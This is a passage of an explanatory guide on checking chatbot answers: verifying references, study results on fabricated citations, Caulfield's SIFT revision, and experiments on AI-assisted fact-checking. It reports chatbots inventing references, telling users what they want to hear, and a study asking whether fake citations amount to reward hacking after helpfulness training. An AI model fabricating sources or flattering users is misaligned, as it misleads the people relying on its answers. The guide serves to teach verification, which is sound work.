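A failed trace does not settle whether attention has declined in some other sense. Edward Vogel, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, told McGinty that his measurements of college students had been "remarkably stable" over 20 years. Gemma Briggs of the Open University told Maybin that an average attention span means little, because attention depends on the task. Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span* reports that people switch between tasks more often than they used to, but that there is little evidence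 that their basic ability to concentrate has suffered. On the goldfish, Felicity Huntingford, who has studied fish behaviour for almost half a century, told Maybin that they learn so well that scientists use them to study memory.

The teacher who wanted to know how often to change activities has lost the only evidence in the chatbot's answer, and she can't simply replace the number with a better one. PolicyViz recommends dividing lessons into ten-minute parts and attributes this advice to research on instruction. Maybin reports that researchers have also debunked the idea that there is a typical length of time people can listen to a lecture. To choose between them, she would have to trace the ten-minute figure to its source too.

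## Checking the references a chatbot supplies

A reader can look up a title, an author or a case number even if the chatbot produced it without consulting a source. Centre College tells students to check whether the work exists, whether its details are correct, and whether it contains what the chatbot claimed. Checking in that order saves time, because a reader who finds that the work doesn't exist can skip the other two checks.

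### Three tests

A reader can check whether a work exists by searching for its title. In *How can I fact-check the information*, a West Hills College library help page, Evans (2025) suggests pasting the whole citation into Google Scholar or the library's search box. The title alone may work better, since a wrong author or year can keep a real paper out of the results. A work that exists may still have nothing to do with the claim, and the chatbot may not have used a source that it names only after answering.

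The reader then checks that the authors, title, journal, volume, year and DOI all describe the same work. A DOI, or digital object identifier, is a permanent code for a publication, and typing it into a free online lookup opens the publication's page. If that page shows a different title, the reference is wrong, even if both works are real.

Finally, she opens the work and looks for the claim. Evans suggests reading the abstract to see whether the paper is on the right topic. This quickly rules out irrelevant papers, but a relevant abstract rarely confirms a specific claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports on 14 models that wrote long research reports with links. The links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lower on factual accuracy than on either of those measures, and accuracy fell as the models searched more.

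Researchers who evaluate chatbots apply much the same tests. For *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, a specialist in gum disease checked every reference that GPT-5.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.0 supplied. A reference counted as completely valid only if the specialist could find the work and it accurately supported what the chatbot had said.

### Where to look

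| Kind of work | Where to look | What to check there |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | PubMed for medicine, Crossref for DOIs, Google Scholar for most subjects | The journal's contents page for that volume |
| Book or chapter | A library catalogue | The author and publisher, and the table of contents for a chapter |
| US court case | CourtListener, a free collection of court opinions | The parties, court and date, then the opinion itself |
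| Archival record | The archive's online catalogue, or published research that uses the collection | The catalogue number and description |
| Web page | The link, then the Internet Archive if the link is dead | The page's title and text |

Checking a reference often takes more than one database. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, two reviewers settled disagreements about references by searching PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and a Chinese database, in that order. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) needed questions about works that didn't exist, and searched CourtListener and three scholarly indexes to make sure that no similar works existed.

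A dead link may once have worked. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked up dead links in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine and counted those with no saved copy as invented. Across ten systems with web search, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 3% and 13% of links were apparently invented. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's research agent had once led to real pages. The archive doesn't have a copy of every page, so a missing copy suggests, but doesn't prove, that a chatbot made up the address.

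### The usual faults

A short list of references can contain several kinds of error. Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023) describes four references that ChatGPT gave a librarian. One had a real author and title but the wrong publisher, another credited the title of a children's book to the wrong author, and the other two did not exist.

Chatbots often credit real people with works they never wrote. *Evaluate GenAI output*, a guide from California State University, Northridge, shows four sources that ChatGPT listed about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*. The authors and collections it named are real, but none of the four essays exists. A student who looked up only an author or a collection would have been falsely reassured, so she needs to search for the essay's title or read the collection's table of contents.

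A chatbot can also give a real paper's title with another paper's identifier. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. One model gave the exact title of a study about fat tissue and the cardiovascular system, but with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another paired an immunotherapy title with the identifier of an economics paper. In 28% of the cases where models named a real paper, the identifier they gave did not lead to it.

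Even when the title and identifier matched, the author list was often wrong. The models got the journal right in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. They usually named the first author correctly and invented the others, so a reader who checks only the first surname would miss most of these errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, but Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet in 28.7%.

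A single wrong detail doesn't show that a chatbot invented the work, because people make such mistakes too. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* cites reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals. Invented references tend to contain more errors. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 100 faulty references in papers from NeurIPS 2025, an AI conference. Sixty-six were completely invented, and all 100 had several wrong details.

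The hardest fault to spot is a correctly cited, real paper that doesn't support the chatbot's claim. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, consider this more common than citing a paper that doesn't exist. A database search won't reveal this fault, so someone has to read the paper.

### Checking one reference

The following reference is a constructed example. Suppose a chatbot writes that ChatGPT invents more than half of the references it gives, and supports the statement with this:

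> Walters, W. H., and Chen, L. (2023). Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT. *Scientific Reports*, 13, 14045.

The chatbot also supplies a DOI. The reader searches for the title and finds the article on the journal's website. At this point, she knows that the paper is real and covers exactly the right subject.

She then compares the details. The title, journal, year and article number match, but the second author is E. I. Wilder, not L. Chen. The chatbot's DOI opens a different article, in *Nature*, about detecting false statements by language models. She corrects the author and DOI using the journal's page.

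The reader still has to read Walters and Wilder's paper to see whether it supports the chatbot's statement. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) reports that Walters and Wilder asked two versions of ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the 636 references. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The paper therefore supports the chatbot's statement for GPT-3.5 but contradicts it for GPT-4. It also can't show how often models released since 2023 invent references. The reader could keep the reference if she rewrote the statement to name GPT-3.5 and the year.

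### How often chatbots invent references

Wake Forest University's ZSR Library reports that when its librarians began a class assignment about three years ago, roughly 30% of the references students got from ChatGPT were completely fake, and another 30–40% were real but had serious errors. In the most recent semester, popular models invented fewer than 10% of references. Most of the remaining problems were wrong DOIs, volume and issue numbers, or authors.

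These are classroom estimates, and the librarians don't say how many references they counted. The early figure covers only ChatGPT, while the later one covers several models. Formal studies of recent models give much more varied results. They include the studies by Topaz and colleagues and by Naser, as well as *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* on neurocritical care, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* on orthopaedic guidelines, and *NitiBench+* (2026) on Thai law.

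| Study | Models | Field and sample | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 26 models released from 2023 to 2026, without web search | 24,518 responses about 69 biomedical passages | 10.2% to 98.4%, and 35.3% for the five models from 2026 |
| Naser | Ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69,557 references in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI | 11.4% to 56.8% |
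| *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 | 300 references on neurocritical care | 28.3% |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | The default version of ChatGPT-5 | 2,736 references on orthopaedics | 7.1% |
| *NitiBench+* | Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, from memory | 6,157 and 3,692 citations of Thai law | None for Claude, one for Gemini |

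The Wake Forest estimate is closest to the ChatGPT-5 result, and the pattern of errors is similar, since fewer than half of ChatGPT-5's references were entirely correct. But an earlier study found a rate of 7.9% for GPT-4o mini, an older model, on an orthopaedic guideline. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so they don't establish a trend, but they show little sign of a large improvement.

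Topaz and colleagues gave the models a harder task than most users would. The models couldn't search the web, the prompt required complete details, and 50 of the 69 passages had included a fabricated reference when published. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated. No model got every detail right in more than 54.6% of its responses.

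In the Thai results, some current models almost never invented a section of law, but others did much worse. The 33 models tested invented 19,815 citations in total, most of which named a law that wasn't in the statute book. Recalling a real section is probably easier than recalling a real paper, because a country has far fewer statutes than there are journal articles, and their sections have simple numbers. The count also covers only whether a section exists, so citing an irrelevant one wouldn't affect a model's score.

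Newer models don't always invent fewer references. In Naser's study, GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%, compared with 48.8% for Haiku 3.5. All ten models did worse when Naser asked for recent work than for foundational work, by 19 percentage points overall. Recent papers probably appear less often in the training data.

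Asking a chatbot for references can itself lead it to invent them. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation. Naboulsi compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, before and after developers had trained them to be helpful. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the trained versions, but not in most of the earlier ones. Naboulsi suspects that this training rewards answers that look well sourced, but accepts that the models might simply be following instructions.

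Evidence is mixed on whether web search prevents chatbots from fabricating references. *Trust, truth and transparency* reports that five of nine models, including two versions of the search tool Perplexity, gave no fabricated references about surgery, while Grok 3 fabricated 34% of its references. *GhostCite* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 14% to 95% across 13 models, with no consistent benefit from online search.

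Software can prevent invented references more reliably by not letting the model write them. The librarian Aaron Tay explains one method in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The software gives each document it retrieves an identifier, and the model cites only that identifier. A separate program checks that the identifier matches a retrieved document and replaces it with the full reference from the database. Tay thinks that academic search tools such as Elicit and Scopus AI have largely solved the problem of invented references. These tools can still misrepresent what a paper says.

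### When an invented work appears in an index

Fabricated references have reached published papers, which makes searching for a title a less reliable way to check a reference. Zhao and colleagues examined 111 million references in four large collections of papers and measured the rise in references they could not match after chatbots became common. They estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references. They also compared bioRxiv preprints with the published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained.

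The number of fabricated references is uncertain. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that another audit led by Topaz flagged 4,046 in the PubMed Central archive over about three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many in that archive for August 2025 alone. They based their estimate on the growth in unmatched references, whereas Topaz's team flagged individual fabricated references. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024.

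Google Scholar can create an entry for such a reference. Tay explains that when Google Scholar can't match a reference in a paper's bibliography to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION". These entries have no abstract and usually no link to the text. They are useful for real works that Google Scholar hasn't indexed, such as books available only in print, but works that don't exist can also get entries. Authors who find such an entry may then cite the work without reading it, which raises its citation count and makes it look more established.

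Tay describes a non-existent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors were real researchers who had published on related topics. Some of the papers citing it were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, so a person may have created it by garbling a real reference. Tay doubts that the dates are reliable, however. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it wrongly answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page that only cited it.

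A citation index can also link a garbled reference to a real work. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the reference, but its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

These entries can mislead researchers as well as students. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar listed several papers citing it, so their audit would probably have missed Tay's example. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues found references they couldn't verify in 69 of about 3,200 papers on AI in education and related fields. They warn that a work that is easy to find in a search system may not be authentic.

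Wake Forest's students typically check references in Google Scholar, so they need to look at what kind of entry they find. A link to the publisher's page or the full text is good evidence that a paper exists. If the entry has neither, students can look for the paper in the journal's contents for that volume. They can also try OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, which, according to Tay, don't create entries for references they can't match.

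### When nobody can find the work

A work that a search fails to find may still exist. It may be missing from the databases, or the chatbot may have reworded its title. Naser rechecked 75 references that software had classed as invented and found that 8 were real.

People ask Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, for articles that a chatbot has cited. In *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (Roth, 2026), she explains that she can't prove an article doesn't exist and can only say, "here's where I'd expect to find it, and I'm not seeing it". Before ChatGPT, she could be fairly sure that a citation someone sent her referred to a real work, even if it was hard to get.

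Archives have a harder task, because a letter or photograph may be the only copy and may not appear in any general index. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these questions cite invented publications or historical documents. Sarah Falls, who leads the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist". In a 2026 blog post, the library calls such searches "time-consuming and ultimately fruitless".

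The 15% is one library's estimate of the share of questions that come from ChatGPT, and not all of these contain an invented reference. There is little research on the wider burden. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, studied how library workers deal with fabricated sources, but their data were 19 Reddit comments.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a large historical archive, warns researchers in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. The notice directs researchers to the official online catalogue and to published scholarship that cites the archive. It stresses that a missing record doesn't mean the ICRC is withholding information. The reference may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented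 the reference.

Public libraries get similar requests for books. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* reports that borrowers asked the librarian Eddie Kristan for invented titles by real authors. The requests increased after special editions of the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *The Philadelphia Inquirer* carried a summer reading list that a freelancer had produced with AI and not checked.

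Falls told Vergano that the Library of Virginia would ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and would probably limit the time its staff spend on verification. Readers who need a librarian's help can make the search easier by sending the chatbot's full reference, saying where it came from, and listing the databases they have already tried.

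## Using a chatbot to check a chatbot

A reader could do much of this checking by asking a chatbot that searches the web whether a claim is true, where a number came from or whether a paper exists. The chatbot would answer in seconds, but advisers disagree about whether readers should use one this way.

Most library guides tell students to leave the AI tool. In the University of Maryland's four steps, which several other institutions have copied, students open a new browser tab to look for support for each claim. Caulfield, who spent years teaching students to leave web pages, now has them do most of the checking inside an AI search tool and leave it at the end. Both approaches have the student finish on a page outside the chatbot, but they differ on how much she should ask the chatbot first. Several studies bear on that question, though none tested Caulfield's current method.

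### From a long prompt to three moves

In *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, Caulfield tells Panke that he ran his standard verification tests on ChatGPT when it came out and thought it was "junk". He changed his mind after chatbots gained web search. A chatbot can then help with a complicated search, go through the results and summarise them. He calls this "scaffolded search".

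Caulfield's best-known tool was a prompt of about 3,000 words, first named SIFT Toolbox and later Deep Background. *Mike Caulfield /projects/* dates it to March 2025. A user pastes the prompt into a chatbot and adds a claim of one or two sentences. The user can then type "another round" to have the chatbot review its own check, or "source table" to see the sources it used. Caulfield admits that the prompt uses up the allowance on free accounts in about two minutes. He also came to think that most people wouldn't paste in thousands of words or pay for a better model.

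He therefore turned to short habits for free tools, mainly Google's AI Mode, which answers questions inside Google Search and doesn't require a login. Simmons University's *Critical Thinking in the Age of AI* describes a November 2025 talk in which he taught three moves, "Get it in, track it down, follow up."

The user gets it in by giving AI Mode the claim and its context, which works better than the few keywords she would use in an ordinary web search. She tracks it down by picking one part of the response and looking for its original source. She needs to do this because a chatbot blends material from many places into what Caulfield calls an "information smoothie", and she can't tell where each part came from. She follows up by asking a neutral question about the evidence. Chatbots tend to tell people what they want to hear, so a request for proof of one side will get a one-sided answer.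 If the story is still developing, she can also ask the chatbot to review the latest information.

### The draft revision of SIFT

In March 2026, Caulfield worked these moves into a draft revision of SIFT itself.

| SIFT (2019) | Draft (2026) | What the reader does in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop and get it in | Puts the claim into the chatbot quickly, without polishing the prompt |
| Investigate the source | Investigate the evidence | Asks follow-up questions about the evidence and its context |
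| Find better coverage | Find better sources | Asks for sources that suit the task, such as more academic or more recent ones, and about any she doesn't recognise |
| Trace claims to their original context | Track it down | Opens the cited pages and checks that the chatbot presented them accurately |

In the last move, the reader leaves the chatbot to check its answer. Caulfield's instruction is "Get out of the LLM to check the LLM", where LLM stands for large language model.

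The draft follows from Caulfield's argument that most people who share a claim online only pass it along, like mail carriers, so there is no point in investigating them. Source research now comes later, when the reader looks at the pages the chatbot has cited. Caulfield also splits "find better coverage" into two tasks, one for the claim and one for the sources. With a search engine, a reader has to find pages to learn what people have written about a claim, but a chatbot can summarise it before she opens any of them.

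He expects that within about two years people will come across most links through AI tools. A big part of checking would then be getting the tool to offer better links at the start, instead of checking every poor one. That would save work, but it would also let the chatbot choose which pages the reader sees.

In replies to readers, Caulfield added that the last three moves can go in any order and that he hadn't settled on the wording of "find better sources". He gave the example of asking a chatbot whether the chocolate industry had funded a study. The chatbot found the conflict-of-interest statement in the paper and answered no. Chatbots are well suited to this task because the reader can check the statement in the paper. His project list still summarises the rebuild as the three moves of 2025 and includes no finished or tested version.

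### Asking for the evidence about a bowling company

In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, Caulfield shows how a follow-up works, starting with a social media post about Bowlero, a company that buys up local bowling centres. The post accused Bowlero of hostility to bowling leagues and connected this with Robert Putnam's book *Bowling Alone*, which links a decline in American society partly to the loss of groups such as these leagues.

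Caulfield pasted the post into AI Mode and didn't read the long response. He then asked, "What is the evidence for and against Bowlero being bad for league play?"

The opening of the first response mostly restated the post's argument, while the second response gave both sides. Critics complain that Bowlero is ruining the sport by favouring profitable parties, and the company argues that bowling centres can't survive any other way. According to the second response, league fees also rise in many places after Bowlero takes over. When Caulfield asked for evidence without first pasting in the post, he got something closer to advice on whether to go bowling there that night. The first step therefore matters even if nobody reads the answer to it, because it tells the chatbot what the question is about.

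According to the second response, one busy Saturday of casual play can bring in about $60,000, while a 36-week league earns about $50,000 a year. Caulfield was fascinated, but he noted that the comparison isn't quite like for like. The league's income works out at about $1,400 a week, presumably for some of the lanes on one evening, whereas the Saturday figure seems to cover a whole centre for a whole day. Many of the response's citations were to Reddit, and he wondered whether the $60,000 figure came from there too.

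Caulfield would trace the figure if he planned to share it, if something depended on it or if it had stirred strong emotion. Otherwise, he tells readers they can stop after the follow-up, having already done more than 99% of people do. That is reasonable for idle curiosity about bowling, but it leaves the reader with a memorable number and no source, which is the problem with any unsourced answer. The follow-up helped Caulfield understand the dispute, as he intended, but it didn't confirm any of the facts in it.

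The method also needs a chatbot that searches, because one that answers from memory will list the evidence for and against from memory too. A community college librarian commented under the post that she had tried another reader's example in three chatbots. Gemini gave sources, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave only answers.

### Caulfield's own tests

Caulfield bases his case for follow-up questions on more than a thousand tests he ran in summer 2025 while updating Google's Super Searchers teaching materials. He graded the answers with an autorater, a scoring program he had built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, even one as simple as "What should a person know about this issue?" Questions about evidence were the most useful for the skills he teaches.

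It's hard to judge how much these tests show. Caulfield doesn't publish the scores, questions or grading criteria with his summary, and he doesn't say whether human judges agreed with the autorater. An autorater may reward long, balanced answers even when they are no more accurate, and asking for both sides tends to produce such answers.

He attributes the improvement to the extra time and context that a second prompt gives the model. If so, a single prompt with both the post and the question about evidence might work equally well. He reports trying the question without the post, but not both in one prompt.

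The tests also graded answers, so they can't show whether people who use the method end up with more accurate beliefs. Google, which makes AI Mode, funded the work. Caulfield calls the revision a draft and says he lacks the resources to test it.

He tested Deep Background partly by hand, opening every link in a large number of responses. He told Panke that the prompt led Gemini 2.5 to invent links, but only from about the tenth or eleventh onwards. If he had opened only the first few, he would have recommended Gemini. Google has since released newer models, but it still makes sense for a reader who has time to open only five of 20 links to choose some from the end of the list.

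### Different answers for different students

Librarians at Wake Forest University's ZSR Library tried the long prompt with their students. They report that it worked very well at first, when small groups used it to test claims from social media. As more students used it, the same claim began to produce inconsistent results, both across tools and in the same tool for different students. The librarians wondered whether the shortcut saved any time.

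They give no figures and don't say whether the chatbots reached opposite verdicts or just cited different sources. Some variation is normal because chatbots can word their answers and searches differently for different users. Caulfield told Panke that the prompt runs on ChatGPT 5 and on paid versions of Claude, so students with other tools or free accounts may have had worse results. The trial is a useful warning about the prompt, but it doesn't measure how often the prompt fails.

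Caulfield has since removed a section in which the chatbot predicted what a fact-checker would say, because users fixated on the verdict. Without a verdict, two students are less likely to notice that their reports contradict each other, but the research behind the reports may differ as much as before. The Wake Forest librarians suggest using these differences by having students compare the sources and reasoning in their results.

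### The same question ten times

*Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) measured how consistently ChatGPT answers the same question. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and his colleagues asked it whether each of 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in nine marketing and management journals was true or false. They asked each question ten times in identical words, using GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding.

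| Result | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 76.5% | 80% |
| Correct answers about hypotheses that the research did not support | 13.6% | 16.4% |
| Hypotheses with ten correct answers | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses with a mixture of correct and wrong answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |
| Hypotheses with ten wrong answers | 13.9% | 13.9% |

The second row matters most to someone checking a claim. When the research had not supported a hypothesis, GPT-5 mini still called it true more than four times out of five. Its overall score of 80% looks good only because most of the hypotheses were supported. Even if the model judged every supported hypothesis correctly, it could reach 80% only if about 76% of the set were supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least about 76%.

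Asking repeatedly exposed some of the errors. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) quotes Cicek as saying in a news release that ChatGPT sometimes answered true five times and false five times. But it was wrong all ten times on about 100 of the hypotheses. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, ten wrong answers in a row would happen for about one in ten million hypotheses.

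Cicek and colleagues advise managers to repeat important prompts and compare the answers, but this would have missed many of the errors in their own study. GPT-5 mini made at least one mistake on 27.1% of the hypotheses, and in about half of those cases it gave the same wrong answer all ten times. When all ten answers agreed, they were wrong about one time in six.

This was a harsher test than most readers would set. Cicek and colleagues don't describe any web search, so ChatGPT was probably predicting what the research had found instead of looking it up. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025. Cicek and colleagues also acknowledge that a published finding can be wrong. HealthDay's headline stretches the result to medical claims, although all the hypotheses came from marketing and management journals.

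The tendency to answer "true" is a good reason to ask for evidence for and against a claim, as Caulfield does, instead of asking whether it is true. Cicek and colleagues didn't test that wording, so it's unclear how much it would help.

### Whether people become better at checking

Two experiments looked at the accuracy of people who checked claims with AI help, and at how they did later without it.

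*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, MIT Media Lab, 2026) reports a study in which 67 people attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and judged them again. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, could search the web, and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. At the end, participants judged new items alone.

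Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But people's accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in the fourth week than in the first session. They got worse at spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

These results don't establish that using AI damaged anyone's skills. No comparison group did the same tasks without AI, so tiredness, boredom or a harder set of items could explain some of the decline. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot, fell less, by 6.8 points, which could be chance. This suggests that part of the larger drop was a short-lived effect of the conversation they had just had. Of the 105 people who joined the study, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

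The evidence that people learned nothing lasting is stronger, since their accuracy at the start of a session did not clearly improve over the month. They weren't good judges of their own learning. Eighteen of the 67 people began the study doubtful about the chatbot and grew more confident in it.

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with 961 Americans, using a fact-checking chatbot they had built, also called Althea. One group read the chatbot's verdict on a claim along with the evidence. A second group explored the claim with its guidance and chose whether to look at the source, existing fact-checks, other evidence or the arguments on each side. A third group checked the claim without Althea, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, the participants who returned judged five new claims without help.

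| Group | People at the start | Correct straight afterwards | Correct on new claims after ten days | Returned after ten days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict | 218 | 84.0% | 60.8% | 70.6% |
| Althea's guidance | 203 | 83.5% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Own search | 321 | 73.2% | 77.1% | 45.8% |
| Unrelated news | 219 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67.3% |

Both groups that used Althea did best immediately afterwards, but on new claims ten days later they did no better than people who had only read the news. Churina and colleagues randomly assigned people to the three groups, so this comparison is fairly solid. The guided group looked at the arguments on each side, which resembles Caulfield's evidence-focused follow-up, but this didn't prepare them to judge new claims on their own any better than reading a verdict did.

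The result for people who did their own searching is much less certain. The researchers added that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and more than half of its members didn't return. Those who did may have been more careful or more interested than the rest. Churina and colleagues report that the group keeps its lead even under pessimistic assumptions about the people who left, but one short session of searching seems too little to explain a 16-point lead. Participants could also use any tools they normally would, and the researchers didn't record which ones, so some may have asked a chatbot.

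In both experiments, the choice of test items may have made the AI look better than it would when checking an unsourced answer. Rani and colleagues tried their chatbot on 55 news items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. Churina and colleagues chose claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged, so Althea could nearly always find an authoritative answer. Fact-checkers are unlikely to have covered a detail such as when a small town rebuilt its bridge. The immediate gains in these studies may therefore be much smaller for the obscure details that chatbots most often get wrong.

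Caulfield responds to the worry that students will stop thinking for themselves. He argues that a chatbot can map out lines of argument that a beginner would never come up with, and that students can learn to find them on their own if they explore such maps over time with a teacher's guidance. Neither experiment tested this, because participants had only one or a few sessions with a chatbot, without a teacher, and nobody asked them to trace the evidence to its source.

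### When a second chatbot agrees

A reader might instead ask a second chatbot about the claim and accept it if the two agree. Whether their agreement counts as independent confirmation depends on where the second answer came from.

Two chatbots can agree because they learned from the same texts. Several models could easily repeat the claim about the eight-second attention span, for example. If both chatbots search the web, they may find the same page. The reader can also cause the agreement herself. If she asks the second chatbot whether the town rebuilt its bridge in 1931, she has supplied the year, and in Cicek's study ChatGPT usually accepted the statements it was given.

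Cicek and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini tended to get the same hypotheses right and the same ones wrong, with a correlation of 0.77 between their scores. Someone who used the newer model to check the older one's answer would often have found support for a mistake. Both models came from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show how often chatbots from different companies share errors.

Churina and colleagues compared products from different companies, though on only ten claims. Perplexity accepted a viral hoax that ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode rejected, so checking its answer against either of the others would have exposed the error. But two of the ten claims were partly true and partly false, and all the tools reduced them to simply true or false, so a reader who tried several tools wouldn't have learned that these claims were mixed.

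| Second check | What agreement is worth |
|---|---|
| Asking the same chatbot again in the same chat | Very little, because its first answer is part of what it responds to |
| Asking the same chatbot in a new chat | Little, because the same model can repeat a mistake every time |
| Asking another company's chatbot without web search | Little, because the two may have learned from the same texts |
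| Asking a chatbot that links to a page the reader has already seen | Nothing new, because it is still one source |
| Asking a chatbot that links to a page with its own evidence | As much as that page is worth, once the reader has opened it and found the claim |

In the last case, the confirmation comes from the page, and the chatbot only helped find it. For the same reason, Caulfield's final move matters more for an unsourced answer than his permission to stop early suggests. Until the reader opens a page outside the chatbot, she only has more text from a language model, with nobody to confirm it.

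Disagreement between chatbots is more informative than agreement. If one chatbot says 1931 and another says 1936, at least one of them is wrong or they are talking about different events, such as a repair and a replacement. The comparison takes a minute and shows that the date needs a proper search.

If she does use a second chatbot, she should start a new chat and leave out the first one's answer. She could ask when the town rebuilt its bridge and which records show it. This departs from Caulfield's advice to start by entering the claim, but it avoids suggesting the year, much as leaving the year out of a web search does. If the chatbot links to the state's bridge records, she can open them and read what the engineers reported.

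## Judging a claim that nothing confirms or refutes

A reader can search carefully, try to trace a claim and ask a second chatbot, and still find no page that supports or contradicts it. Library guides give little help here. In the last of the four Maryland steps, as Kalamazoo College reproduces them, students "make a judgment call" about what is true, misleading or factually incorrect. Georgetown University Library's *Evaluating AI-Generated Content* and The Chicago School offer the same three options, none of which fits a claim that the reader can neither confirm nor refute. Many students probably see this wording, since more than 120 universities have adopted the Maryland module since 2023, according to Maryland Today's *UMD Libraries’ AI Literacy Module Adopted by 120-Plus Universities Worldwide*.

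The University of Alberta's *How do I evaluate content from generative AI tools?* (2025) tells readers to look for reliable sources that corroborate the claim, but not what to do if there are none. Evans, the West Hills College librarian, considers a claim "probably a hallucination" if the linked page doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the chatbot reported. That goes too far, because a chatbot can produce a true claim from its training data and attach the wrong link. A bad link means the chatbot hasn't supported its claim, so the reader still has to search. Evans also recommends searching when a claim has no link, but she gives no rule for when the search finds nothing.

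### What a check can show

It helps to allow for five results instead of three. The examples in this table are possible outcomes of checking the claim that a small town rebuilt its bridge in 1931.

| Result | Example | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | State bridge records give 1931 | Use the claim and cite the records |
| Contradicted | The records show that the work took place in 1936 | Correct the claim or drop it |
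| Partly right | The records show a repair in 1931 and a replacement in 1936 | Rewrite the claim to match the records |
| Not found | No page or record gives a date | Ask an expert, attribute the claim with a warning, or drop it |
| Not checkable by search | The chatbot adds that the town should have acted sooner | Check the facts behind the opinion and judge the reasoning |

A claim counts as contradicted only if whoever wrote the conflicting source was in a good position to know. If a travel blog gives a different year for the bridge, the reader has a reason to keep looking, but not to correct the chatbot.

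Sources can also contradict a claim by explaining that nobody knows the answer. Wineburg and Ziv (2024), in *What Makes Students (and the Rest of Us) Fall for AI Misinformation?*, describe asking a chatbot about the Battle of Lexington, which began the American Revolution. It answered that an unknown British soldier had started the fighting, but nobody knows who fired first. A student who looked this up would find historians discussing the uncertainty, so she should mark the claim as contradicted and write that the answer is unknown. The chatbot also reported that two or three British soldiers died in the skirmish, although none did.

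If the reader finds nothing that confirms or refutes the claim, what she does with it depends on how she wants to use it. She could write "ChatGPT gives 1931, but I found no record of it" in her own notes or in an email to the town's archivist. In an essay, she would usually do better to leave the date out, because that sentence would give her readers nothing to check and some of them may remember the date without the warning.

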